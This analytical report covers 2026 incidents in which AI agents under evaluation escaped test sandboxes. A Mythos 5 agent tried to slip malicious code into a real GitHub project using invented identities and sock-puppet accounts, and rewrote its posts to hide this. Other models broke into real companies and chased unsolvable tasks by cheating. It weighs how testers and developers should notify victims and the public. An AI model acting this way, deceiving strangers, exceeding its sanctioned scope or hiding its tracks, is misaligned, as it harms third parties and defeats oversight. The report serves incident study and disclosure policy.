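Unusual activity can easily go unnoticed in testing, as METR found. Its post with the scan result was mainly about attacks on METR by outsiders. In one attack, a thief used a stolen access key for three weeks and ran up about $600,000 in usage. METR explained that its staff had got used to strange errors because its large tests often produced them.

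Anthropic's August check of its internal tests was a more informative negative result because it found near misses, which showed that the search could detect at least some problems. Anthropic had scanned recent transcripts for cases in which a model broke out of its sandbox or exploited a misconfigured one. It found no breakouts in tests run with its own sandbox software. It did find several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

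## The UK AI Security Institute reports on its own test, July to November 2026

On 28 July, the day after Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had broken into, AISI discovered an incident in its own test. Its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the machines. AISI recorded the incident as INC-2026-07-28-01 and published an account on 4 August.

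The agents had been acting outside the exercise since 25 July, so AISI took about three days to notice, while Anthropic had taken months. AISI was partly lucky, because it was not monitoring the tests themselves as they ran. The alert came from general network monitoring, which picked up one agent using Tor to get round a restriction on GitHub.

### What the agents did

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two versions of a simulated network. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters for hacking. In 10 of the runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

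The worst run lasted more than 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words connected with the fictional network and found a real GitHub project that matched by coincidence. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that neither of the two developers the agent then targeted had any link to AISI or the test. The agent wrongly believed that a machine inside the exercise would install the project's next release. It offered the maintainer a working bug fix with malicious code hidden in it, wrote to both developers under invented names, and used a second account to vouch for the fix. A computer science student warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected it.

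The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol were much less serious. The model used the GitHub token that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public, and it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. OpenAI says there is no evidence that any real system contacted the server, which disappeared when the test ended.

### Who heard, and when

| Recipient | When AISI told them |
|---|---|
| Authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre | 28 July |
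| GitHub | Before publication on 4 August; AISI's post gives no date |
| The maintainer and the student | By 4 August; no date |
| Anthropic | By 4 August; no date |
| OpenAI | 3 August |
| The public | 4 August |

The list of people contacted comes from AISI's technical report, as summarised in SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The date for OpenAI comes from OpenAI. AISI's post says how quickly the institute contained the incident, but not how quickly it warned the people its agent had targeted.

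The agent had sent five file transfers under false names, and two of them contained malicious files. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the software-security company Socket, reports that AISI could not establish whether the recipients had opened them. A delay of a day or two could have mattered to the recipients, because stopping the agent did not remove files already in their inboxes. AISI had found the malicious code on GitHub within hours of the alert, and could have sent a two-line warning that day without knowing anything about the other runs.

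The six-day delay in telling OpenAI is easier to excuse. AISI had to review 212,840 messages across all 122 runs, and only one run involved misconduct by an OpenAI model. AISI had already stopped the tests, so the delay exposed nobody to further harm from them. But OpenAI was investigating the Hugging Face break-in at the time, and earlier notice might have prompted it to check other outside tests in which its models had internet access. In its statement of 4 August, OpenAI didn't complain about the delay, but it promised to set up clearer procedures for reporting incidents in tests by outside partners.

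### What GitHub needed to know

GitHub had its own reasons to want prompt notice. In one run, an agent's code executed inside at least 53 containers (isolated environments) that GitHub operates to process users' software. AISI found no sign that the code had escaped them. GitHub could check this better than AISI could, but it needed AISI's transcripts to know where to look.

GitHub had already suspended an account that one of the agents was using, and the agent had appealed, posing as a human. AISI ended every run on 28 July, so this exchange must have happened during the test. It would have looked to GitHub like an ordinary case of abuse.

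AISI and GitHub then removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had dealt with. A warning from an unknown tester looks like a fraud, a problem the bicycle shop's contractor also had, and going through the platform helps with this. The problem was worse here because the developers had just received messages from people who did not exist. An e-mail from a stranger claiming to work for the British government could easily have looked like the agent's next attempt, but GitHub could confirm that it was genuine.

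Removing the material also removes evidence. The agent had rewritten its own earlier posts to make them look harmless, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler said made independent records important. The GitHub discussion was also the student's evidence that he had been right. An evaluator should therefore save a copy and offer it to the people involved before anyone deletes the original.

Besides using GitHub, the agents sent files through a transfer service, and GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with companies that provide internet addresses and connections. AISI wrote that it had contacted "other affected parties" but didn't say whether these companies were among them.

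### The student who was right

The student was Sinan Can Demir of the University of Texas at Dallas, whose story Reuters (2026) reported on 20 August. He had been turned down for more than 20 internships and was looking for projects to contribute to when he noticed the suspicious code. The agent used two accounts to insist in detail that he was wrong, and he began to wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He checked the code with Anthropic's Claude, not knowing that the agent he was arguing with was also a Claude model, and stood by his accusation. He thought he had caught a human hacker until AISI contacted him.

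People in Demir's position need to know which accounts and messages were false, for the same reason the users of r/changemyview did. Demir also had a reputation at stake, since the agent had contradicted him in public on a site where employers look at programmers' work. A private message to him wouldn't correct the accusation for the people who had read it. The maintainer had largely settled the matter by publicly rejecting the code for security reasons. If the maintainer had sided with the agent, AISI would have owed Demir a correction in the same discussion.

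AISI could also have given him more credit. In the opening summary of its August post, it says that a human maintainer caught the malicious code. It mentions the member of the public who tested the code only much further down, and doesn't say that his warning came first. People who report software flaws normally get credit, and a line in a government report would have helped a student looking for an internship a lot. AISI may have offered him credit, but it declined to comment to Reuters beyond its report.

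There were good reasons not to name anyone without asking, but the events had happened on a public website, and Reuters identified the project within 16 days from archived messages. SC Media then printed the maintainer's username, although Reuters had been unable to reach the maintainer. An evaluator can't prevent this, but it can warn people in its first notice that journalists may find them. Before publishing, it can also ask them what they would like left out.

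### Whether anybody was harmed

In August, AISI wrote that its investigations "have not evidenced any resulting real-world harm". In its post of 23 October, it wrote that "no real-world harm was caused". Unlike the August statement, the October one rules out harm that nobody had found, such as harm from a malicious file that somebody opened. It is justified only if AISI had established in the meantime that nobody opened such a file.

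Even the more careful version needs qualifying, because the agent briefly gained control of the isolated environment in which Demir tested the code. It got no further and took no credentials only because Demir had taken precautions. AISI did acknowledge that some actions had a limited effect in contained circumstances, and its technical report describes those actions.

Others classify the case differently. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) lists software developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed. OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) treats the deception itself as a harm, though an AI system wrote the entry and it does not represent the OECD's official view. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic saying the model's actions "impacted real people and organizations".

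It makes more sense to split the incident in two. The attempt to get malicious code into the project failed, so it was a near miss. The attempt to deceive two developers and discredit a student was more than a near miss, because they received the messages and had to deal with them.

### Why publish a near miss

AISI said it went public partly because it had never before seen a model make such a serious unprompted attempt to deceive real people. It also wanted other evaluators to learn from its mistakes and other organisations to prepare. It admitted that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow and had depended on people being vigilant.

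That last reason is the most persuasive. If the maintainer had been in a hurry and accepted the fix, everyone who later downloaded the software could have been infected, and AISI would certainly have had to publish. But its test would have had the same faults, and other evaluators would have needed the same advice, because the two cases differ only in how carefully two strangers read the code.

Near misses are also more common than completed harm, so they reveal a risk earlier. Agents exceeded their limits in about 8 per cent of AISI's runs. If AISI had counted only proven damage, the figure would have been zero and the set-up would have looked safe.

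The main objection is that such reports alarm people about something that happened in artificial conditions. The public can't buy these models with the filters off, and AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. AISI included these caveats in its post, but such caveats rarely appear in headlines. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new tools.

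AISI has no model to sell, so that suspicion applies less to it than to a developer. But it benefits when the public believes models need testing, and parts of its post read like an advertisement for the institute. For example, it described the deception as "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", and said it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation. But the evaluation was not under control, because the agent spent more than a day deceiving strangers.

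Still, silence would have been worse, and it probably wouldn't have lasted. Once AISI had told Demir that he had been arguing with an AI agent, he was free to tell anyone. The public would then have learned from a newspaper that a government laboratory had exposed a student to an AI agent and kept quiet about it. An evaluator that notifies people it has deceived should assume the story will come out.

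AISI described the four most serious kinds of behaviour in its post and listed all 19 actions in the technical report. That seems about right, because not every near miss needs an announcement. An entry in the list is enough for a server that nobody contacted, but an attack that failed only because an outsider was alert deserves a public account, as does a fault that other evaluators may share.

### Dividing the blame

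Mythos 5 looked far worse than GPT-5.6 Sol when the figures of 17 and two were compared. The Hacker News warned that this "is a count, not a rate", and that AISI had not shown it tested the models under matching conditions. AISI's post gives the number of runs, which allows a rough comparison of rates. Mythos 5 exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent.

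That is still a large gap, but the measurement has flaws. In the two most serious Mythos 5 runs, AISI mistakenly gave the agents instructions written for the other version of the network. Under those instructions, the machine the agents were supposed to attack first was off limits. The runs also influenced each other, because agents in some runs found and reused accounts that agents in other runs had left behind.

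The wrong instructions were one of several faults on AISI's side. It had also given the agents open internet access without telling them how they could use it, and had no monitoring that could block actions in real time. AISI listed all of these faults and admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider a risk it had accepted for weaker models. Its account was more candid than OpenAI's first statement in July. But AISI's conclusion that its choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree" is too mild, because the agents could not have contacted anyone without the connection AISI gave them.

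Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access at all. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open access and the missing filters. AISI defended such settings as common practice in testing. They were not universal, since Anthropic intended most of its own hacking tests to run offline.

Other critics paid more attention to the model. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that it had gone beyond hacking and engaged in "interactive deception". Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, classed the case as "genie behavior". Gooding was more concerned about volunteer maintainers, who judge a contribution partly by the contributor's history and by what other users say about it. An agent can fake both, and understaffed projects may not cope if agents try this on many of them at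 once.

Anthropic did not dispute its share. In October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) also reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

AISI and Anthropic can reasonably share the blame. A tester should not connect an agent to the internet without limits, but a tester's carelessness does not excuse a model's lying to strangers. Demir and the maintainer had no part in arranging the test. AISI chose the model, removed its filters and started the run, so whatever the model's faults, AISI owed them notice, an explanation and any help they needed.

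### A public tester that depends on the companies it tests

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology but has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile its access is. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. The request showed how quickly a tester can lose access, although it concerned who would see new models first and not the July incident.

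This dependence gives AISI a reason to go easy on a developer. Its own mistakes gave it a reason to do the opposite, since a report that concentrates on a deceptive model draws attention away from a badly designed test. The August post shows little sign of leniency toward developers. It named Mythos 5 at once and gave the number of actions by each company's model. The post's mild wording about AISI's own choices is some sign that AISI played down its mistakes.

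The next incident may be harder to report. Developers let AISI switch off their filters because they trust it, and they could withdraw that permission from an evaluator that admits to an accident. Developers could reduce the temptation to stay silent by promising in advance not to withdraw access from an evaluator for promptly reporting an accident. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024 would similarly protect researchers' accounts, but only if the researchers had followed the rules.

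After the incident, AISI suspended staff access to four models and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It set three conditions for restarting the tests: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring while a test is running, and a review of how it designs tests. AISI reported on 1 October that it had met all three, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre.

None of those conditions concerns notification. AISI handled notification reasonably well in July, apart from the missing dates, but it was improvising, and it had a helpful platform and only a handful of affected people. A written procedure would specify who contacts a targeted person on the first day and what the message contains.

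Such a procedure would have influence beyond AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help set requirements for British firms that test AI. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) that it wanted to contribute to industry standards without mandating requirements for developers. AISI has had to notify a deceived student and clean up with a platform's help, so it has experience that other evaluators lack and could publish what it learned.

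### What the later investigation added

In August, AISI could not say whether the agent had known that it was dealing with real people, because Anthropic's service had provided only summaries of the model's reasoning, not the full text. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later worked from the full reasoning and unredacted transcripts, under terms agreed with Anthropic. AISI published their investigation on 23 October and released it as a research paper in November.

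They found that Mythos 5 had often concluded, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. For example, it often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file.

The researchers then tested whether better information would have stopped the attack. During long tasks, the model writes a summary of its work and continues from it. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation, where it could harm nobody. With about four additions, Mythos 5 was more likely than not to say, if asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still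 went ahead with the attack every time when given all 16.

A section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much more effect, and the model attacked in only three of 25 attempts. This makes AISI's failure to set rules for using the internet look more serious than it did in August, since a plain prohibition might well have prevented the worst of the incident. But the three attacks also show that a prohibition isn't enough on its own. The experiment may understate how well a prohibition works, because testers would normally put it in the original instructions, not in a summary written halfway through.

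The investigation was also fairer to Anthropic than the August figures had been. Six of the seven models compared, including GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. Mythos 5 still gave invalid justifications more often than any other model. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack, but the researchers think this may be partly because it suspected its conduct was being tested.

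Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says everything around it is simulated. An evaluator looking for near misses in old transcripts will find many such claims, but in July an agent that made them was writing to real people.

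## One test contractor and four laboratories, July to September 2026

AISI ran its own test, so it could decide when to warn people and when to publish. That is harder for an evaluator that works for several developers. Irregular tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, and in 2026 models from all four broke into real companies' systems during its tests. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta announced this within a week of one another. Google said nothing in public until 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal had approached it.

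### The scenario and the open connection

In the scenario behind several of the incidents, a dishonest employee of a medium-sized company wants sensitive data from its live database, and the model has to help. Irregular wanted to know whether a model could carry out the whole theft, from surveying the company's systems and finding private keys to taking the data and avoiding detection. The instructions named an invented company and gave the internal addresses of its simulated network.

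The name matched a real web domain. In most runs the models attacked the simulated network, but in a few they targeted the real domain, which they could reach through an internet connection. One model also visited a site with a similar name and collected publicly posted credentials.

Irregular adds that the real site lacked several common security practices, so most leading models could have exploited it easily. It concludes that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model. That is probably right about hacking skill but doubtful about behaviour, because Anthropic's Opus 4.7 copied data and deleted a user's account, while Google says Gemini stopped once it was in. The site's weakness also made a quick warning more important, since a criminal could have got in just as easily.

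It is less clear why the connection was open. Irregular and its customers mostly called it a misconfiguration. But Sabin (2026), in *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing*, cites a source who said the laboratories and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. According to Constantin, OpenAI blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular. So some staff may have thought the connection was intended, even though the models were told they were offline. Irregular seems to accept part of this, since the first lesson it lists is to document each test's set-up more clearly with its customers.

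### Who told whom

Irregular learned of the problem from a customer, Anthropic, which found the break-ins in its own records and told Irregular on 27 July, the same day it contacted the affected organisations. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July. It later told Sabin that in late July it had notified all "relevant labs", which would include Meta and Google.

| Developer | When it and Irregular spoke | When it told the public | Time between |
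|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27 July (Anthropic told Irregular) | 30 July | 3 days |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Late July | 5 August | About a week |
| Google | Late July | 18 September | At least 7 weeks |

Irregular probably told Google about the break-ins in late July. i24NEWS's *Google Says Gemini Accessed External Companies' Systems During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) and TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) both give that date, though it may come only from Irregular. 凤凰网's *Gemini入侵三家公司，谷歌为何数月后才披露？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's story, reports that Irregular told Google in May, which would mean Irregular knew about the break-ins two months before it heard from Anthropic. The Chinese article may have confused the month of the notice with the month of the break-ins.

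OpenAI's statement of 4 August covered both this incident and the one at AISI. One of its models had used a basic flaw to get into a real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way. OpenAI did not name the model or say when the break-in happened.

Meta said in a shorter statement that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", and blamed Irregular's misconfiguration for the internet access. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* (2026) dates the statement to Wednesday 5 August, although an Associated Press story the next day says Thursday. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the model had altered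 the third party's internal environment. The third party would need to know about any such changes to undo them. Meta promised a report at the end of its investigation, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

The dates when the affected companies heard are much harder to establish. Google told Sabin that its security team had contacted all three companies Gemini entered, but gave no date. If Google itself learned of the break-ins in late July, the companies heard about two months after the break-ins at the earliest and about four months after, in mid-September, at the latest. OpenAI wrote that "affected third parties were notified", without saying when or by whom. Only Anthropic gave a date for its notices.

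### Google's reasons for staying quiet

Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, explained the decision by saying that the model had guessed credentials for websites it thought were part of the test, and had stopped in all three cases. Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026) reports that Google called this "mistaken identity" and did not regard it as misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). Google also said that no announcement was needed because there had been no damage.

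Google had a reasonable case. A warning is most useful to people who can act on it, and Google says it warned the three companies. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, reports that Gemini retrieved no information from them, so they had no need to alert their customers. Irregular had fixed the fault, and Anthropic had described it publicly on 30 July, so other evaluators already had a reason to check their own sandboxes.

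Publicity might also have harmed the three companies it was supposed to help, because journalists would have looked for them, as they did for the programmers whom AISI's agent had targeted. If developers announced every minor intrusion, readers might stop paying attention to the serious ones.

### Reasons to publish anyway

According to 凤凰网, Kai Chen, who leads alignment work at OpenAI, told the Journal that a finding can be worth sharing even if it involved no harm and showed no wider pattern. Chen was discussing a new framework for reporting incidents, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in seeing its competitors disclose as much as it had. But other evaluators do learn from harmless cases. Someone running a similar test wants to know how often models leave the simulation, how they get out, and what makes them stop.

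The other objection is that Google decided every question in its own favour. It judged that there was no harm, that the model had behaved well and that nobody else needed to know. These judgements may have been honest, but outsiders could not check them while the incident was secret. A developer selling a model also has a reason to classify an intrusion as a mix-up.

Google compared Gemini to ethical hackers, who help companies find flaws through reward programmes. The comparison weakens Google's case, because companies that run such programmes invite people to test their systems and limit what they may do, and nobody had invited Gemini. Ethical hackers also often publish their findings once the company has fixed the flaw. Google's own Project Zero publishes other companies' flaws on a fixed schedule, even if those companies would prefer it to wait.

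### How the two cases hold up

The claim that Google told the affected companies may well be true, but Google has not named them, so nobody can ask them when they heard or what the notice contained. The date matters even if Gemini took nothing, because anybody else could have used the same weaknesses until somebody warned the companies. Two of them had working credentials in public code repositories, and the third had a password that a model could guess.

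Gemini stopped in all three runs, which counts in Google's favour, though in one it stopped only after guessing passwords until one worked. Anthropic's research model had also stopped when it recognised a real company, but replays suggested that this may have been chance. Three stops are better evidence than one, but a model that stopped only half the time would still stop three times in a row in one case out of eight. Replaying Gemini's three runs would show how reliably it stops.

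If Gemini really does stop more reliably than other models, other developers would want to know how Google achieved that, which was a reason to publish. Adkins herself said the incidents showed why it was important to train models to behave responsibly.

Google's "mistaken identity" explanation also resembles the one Anthropic gave in July and withdrew nine days before Google made its statement. Gemini is a different model, and Google may be right about it. But Anthropic changed its mind after weeks of experiments, and Google gave outsiders no comparable evidence in its statement.

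Google has the stronger argument about whether other evaluators needed to hear the most basic fact from it, because by 5 August three developers had already said that Irregular's sandbox was connected to the internet. A fourth announcement would still have added detail about the routes. Only one of Gemini's three targets seems to have shared its name with the fictional company. An evaluator that had responded by choosing a more unusual name would still have been exposed to the other route, through credentials on public sites.

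Silence also misled people comparing developers. Throughout August, Google appeared to be the only customer whose models had stayed inside Irregular's tests. A government or business choosing between models could have counted that in Gemini's favour.

The weakest part of Google's position is that it uses misalignment as the test for disclosure. Anthropic took a similar view of its own models in July and published anyway. Whether the model was misaligned makes no difference to a company whose password it guessed, or to an evaluator with the same open connection.

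Private notice was enough for the three companies, provided it came quickly, but other people also needed to know. In early August, Google could have published a paragraph to say that Gemini had entered three companies' systems and had since stopped, and to explain how it got in. It could have done this without identifying the victims, and left the question of misalignment for later.

### One issue or several victims

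Irregular says that every disclosure after 30 July concerned the same underlying issue and that these were "not materially separate incidents". Constantin largely agrees. She argues that one misconfigured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier, whereas four laboratories losing control of four models would be evidence of what models can do. The Next Web reached a similar conclusion in September, reporting that the same partner had built the evaluations behind all four of Anthropic's incidents.

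This is mostly right about the cause. The models all got out through the same kind of connection, and closing it stopped them all. Readers who saw four announcements in seven weeks could easily have thought the problem was spreading.

But Irregular also says the issue came from "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with the other accounts. The clash of names explains one of Anthropic's four incidents and apparently one of Google's three break-ins. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, and Google's break-ins happened in May. So the fault, or several similar faults, affected tests over at least four months, and Irregular's customers were still finding the consequences after the company had declared the matter resolved.

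Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, but a single job can involve thousands of simulations. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a job with 5,000 such simulations would have about a 39 per cent chance of producing at least one incident.

Nobody has published a list of the victims, so any count from the public accounts is rough. Counting one organisation for each of Anthropic's four incidents, one each for OpenAI and Meta, and three for Google gives nine, if all of them were different. The company with the matching name was probably counted more than once, because Irregular says that different models targeted its domain. If models from all four developers broke into it and no other organisation was counted twice, the total is six. Neither figure includes the other 14 systems that ran the package from PyPI.

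For the company with the matching name, "one issue" could then mean at least seven break-ins, four by Opus 4.7 and one by each of the other developers' models. It would need to know about all of them. If it had heard from Anthropic on 27 July, changed its passwords and restored the deleted account, it might reasonably have thought the matter was over, even if another developer's model had changed something else in its systems. Each developer's notice would describe only part of the damage, and only Irregular could compile the full list.

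Irregular can therefore count one fault when it explains what it had to repair, but it has to count every victim and every intrusion to work out whom to warn and about what.

### What a testing contract should settle

Developers have begun to change the terms on which outsiders test their models. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, The Next Web reports. OpenAI promised in August to review how it agrees with testers on scope, internet access, credential handling, when to stop a test and how to report an incident, but it did not propose a deadline for any notice.

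Both sides should keep complete records. Anthropic could search for incidents because it had the test transcripts, whereas OpenAI's first account relied on Irregular's investigation. Both sides should also keep the records for a long time, because a rule to delete transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence of Anthropic's January incident before anybody looked for it.

Irregular wants the parties to agree in advance on how they will share transcripts. This is sensible because a transcript can contain an unreleased model's output, the contractor's test design and a third party's private data. But an affected company needs only the indicators and a list of what the agent copied or changed. The contract could let either side share these immediately without the other's permission, and the two sides could settle the rest later.

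The next term is who contacts the affected party. A message from a well-known developer such as Google is less likely to look like a fraud, but the contractor can see what every customer's model did. The simplest arrangement would be that whichever of them finds the intrusion sends a short warning, and the contractor follows with a full list covering all its customers' models. The list can describe "a model under test" without naming the developer. If the contractor misses its deadline, the developer should send what it knows.

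One day is long enough to send the first warning after somebody has credible evidence. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, while it confirmed the details of three incidents, but a warning to change a password can go out before that work is finished. The full list might take a week.

The contract also has to specify what the contractor may tell its other customers. The behaviour of an unreleased Claude model is Anthropic's secret, but the live connection in Irregular's sandbox is not. Irregular could have told OpenAI on 27 July to stop its tests and check its records without mentioning Anthropic. Irregular took two days, which is fairly quick for a company that had to work out which customers the fault affected. Still, a contract should let the contractor send that message the same day and require it to suspend the test for everyone.

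Confidentiality did the most damage in public statements. PBS reported that when Anthropic published its account on 30 July, Irregular posted only a general comment on X about the need for closer cooperation. In early August, Irregular told Reuters that Meta's incident was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as Anthropic's and that there were no open issues. According to Irregular's own dates, it had already told Google about Gemini by then, but a reader of the Reuters statement would have counted only three affected developers.

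Irregular's longer account is undated. In it, Irregular says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but later says it gave "some of the relevant parties" time to finish. If Irregular published the account before 18 September, it left Google out of those customers. If it published later, it had waited seven weeks for Google, which had never planned to comment publicly.

A contractor has good reasons to let its customers disclose first. The customers know their models better, and laboratories would not send unreleased models to a company that might announce the results. But waiting for every customer lets the most reluctant one block disclosure. Security researchers solved a similar problem with deadlines. A contract could let the contractor publish an account of its own fault after two weeks, without naming any developer. That should be enough time, given that Anthropic,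 OpenAI and Meta each published within nine days of discussing the fault with Irregular.

Leaving out the developer's name may not protect it for long. Irregular has few customers of this size, and after 5 August anybody who read that a fourth laboratory was involved would have suspected Google. The developer should expect this and prepare its own statement. The contract term would also have to be standard across the industry, or a developer that wanted silence could hire a contractor that offered it.

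In the bicycle-shop example, the contractor's engineer finds the transcript on 24 March. Under these terms, the contractor would suspend the test and alert its other customers that day. The shop would get a call by 25 March and the full list by 31 March. By 7 April, the contractor would publish an account that did not mention the shop.

But the shop would not have signed this contract, and outsiders usually can't enforce a contract unless it gives them that right. If the contractor and the developer both preferred to say nothing, neither would have a reason to enforce the deadline. The contract could give affected parties a right to receive the notice and to recover the cost of repairs. It could also require the contractor to send a copy of every notice to an independent party, who would know if the shop had not received one.

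## What was published, what was withheld and who could check, August to December 2026

A testing contract can set a deadline for an account of an incident, but someone still has to decide what the account includes. The first accounts in July were short. From late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI published much longer ones that described flaws and quoted the models' reasoning, but left some things out. The three organizations also gave a few outsiders access to unpublished material.

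### Seven kinds of detail

An incident account mixes several kinds of detail, and a good reason for withholding one of them rarely covers the rest.

| Kind of detail | Whom it helps | How someone could misuse it | When to release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names of affected parties | Their customers and partners | To pick a target with known weaknesses, or to harass people | When the party agrees, or when its customers need to act |
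| Fixed flaws | People still running the old version | To attack those who have not updated | Program and version at once, details after users have had time to update |
| Unfixed flaws | The software's maker, and users who could switch it off | To attack every user | To the maker at once, to the public after a fix or a deadline |
| Indicators | Anyone who may have been affected without knowing it | Very little, unless a password or server still works | As soon as the evaluator has disabled anything live |
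| Transcripts | The affected party, and researchers studying the model | To copy an attack or read private data | Relevant parts to the affected party at once, a redacted version to the public later |
| Test design | Other evaluators | To train a model to pass the test | Faults at once, tasks and answers when the test is retired |
| Statements of capability | Defenders and governments | To advertise a model, or to show criminals what works | In general terms, at once |

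Indicators should usually be published first, because they help people who don't yet know that a test affected them, and an attacker gains little from the name of a file that no longer exists.

One such indicator was the name of the PyPI package, which Anthropic left out in July. Corgea compared Anthropic's account with public catalogues of malicious packages and guessed that a package uploaded in June was the likely match. If Corgea was right, anyone could already read what the package did, but if not, some companies may have searched their records for the wrong package.

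Deciding when to publish details of a fixed flaw is harder, because it depends on who has to install the fix. Hugging Face could repair its own servers and protect all its users at once. JFrog could only release a new version of Artifactory, which each company running its own copy then had to install. Details that are safe to publish after a repair like Hugging Face's may still be dangerous after a release like JFrog's, while some companies are running the old version.

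### OpenAI's report of 26 August

OpenAI published a lot of technical detail in its report, identifying the parts of Artifactory and of Hugging Face's systems where the agents had found flaws and outlining how the agents had combined them. By then it had reported the Artifactory flaws to JFrog and helped to check the patches. JFrog had released its fix by 28 July, so customers had at least 29 days to install it before OpenAI described the flaws. At the time, Project Zero still allowed 30 days between a patch and the publication of details.

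Publishing this much detail seems defensible, though other evaluators could have learned the main lessons from less. Those lessons are that a shared software store can become a way out of a sandbox, and that agents in separate runs can use it to find each other. The exact location of each flaw mainly helps security staff who are checking an old copy of Artifactory, and attackers who are looking for one.

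OpenAI was more careful with names. It masked "Organization 1" and did not name a screenshot service and a web-testing service that the agents had used to relay information. It named Modal, whose part in the incident was already public, and quoted Modal's assurance that its platform had not been compromised.

The report also contains some indicators, including the names of two administrator accounts that the agents created in Artifactory. Those accounts existed only on OpenAI's system, so the names are of little use to anyone else. An affected company needs traces that could appear in its own logs.

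The most useful detail OpenAI published for other evaluators was that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. Tasks that may be impossible seem to have pushed the agents towards cheating. Any evaluator using the same test could remove those tasks the same day, and attackers could not use the information.

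OpenAI's statements about the agents' capabilities call for more careful reading. It reported that in under 13 hours the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to controlling several clusters of servers. That figure helps other companies judge how quickly they would have to respond. Later in the report, OpenAI called for "deeper adoption of AI for defensive purposes". That may be good advice, but OpenAI also sells AI for those purposes.

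### How quickly agents use what they read

People who set disclosure deadlines assume that attackers need time to turn published information into an attack. The Hugging Face incident gives a rough idea of how little time AI agents may need once they have a working method.

At about 04:40 on 11 July, one agent found a way to read private files on a Hugging Face server. Other agents reproduced the method and posted it to the message board. By 06:00, the share of the board's agents taking part in the attack was rising rapidly from about 20 per cent, and it eventually passed 90 per cent. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

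Eight days later, according to OpenAI, agents noticed that the machine they were running on had a recently published Linux flaw. They fetched the public attack code for it, adapted it to that machine and took control.

The two cases suggest that an agent can complete the final step, from a description of a flaw to a working attack, within hours. But in both cases somebody had already done the hardest part, and the agents had far more computing power than most criminals could afford. Neither case shows how long an agent needs to work backwards from a patch to the flaw, the step that worried Silvanovich when Project Zero changed its deadlines.

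Agents that can find a flaw from its fix weaken the argument for waiting a long time after releasing the fix to publish the details. Suppose a company installs updates on the first of each month, a fix comes out on the second, and an attacker's agent needs one day to find the flaw from it. The company is exposed for about four weeks whether or not anyone publishes the details. Withholding them still helps against attackers without such an agent, though there will be fewer of those attackers each year.

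The name of the program, the affected versions and the advice to update have become more urgent, and an evaluator can publish them in two sentences on the day the fix comes out. The evaluator should release a working method last, if at all, because that is what spread so quickly on the message board.

### The transcript that Anthropic promised

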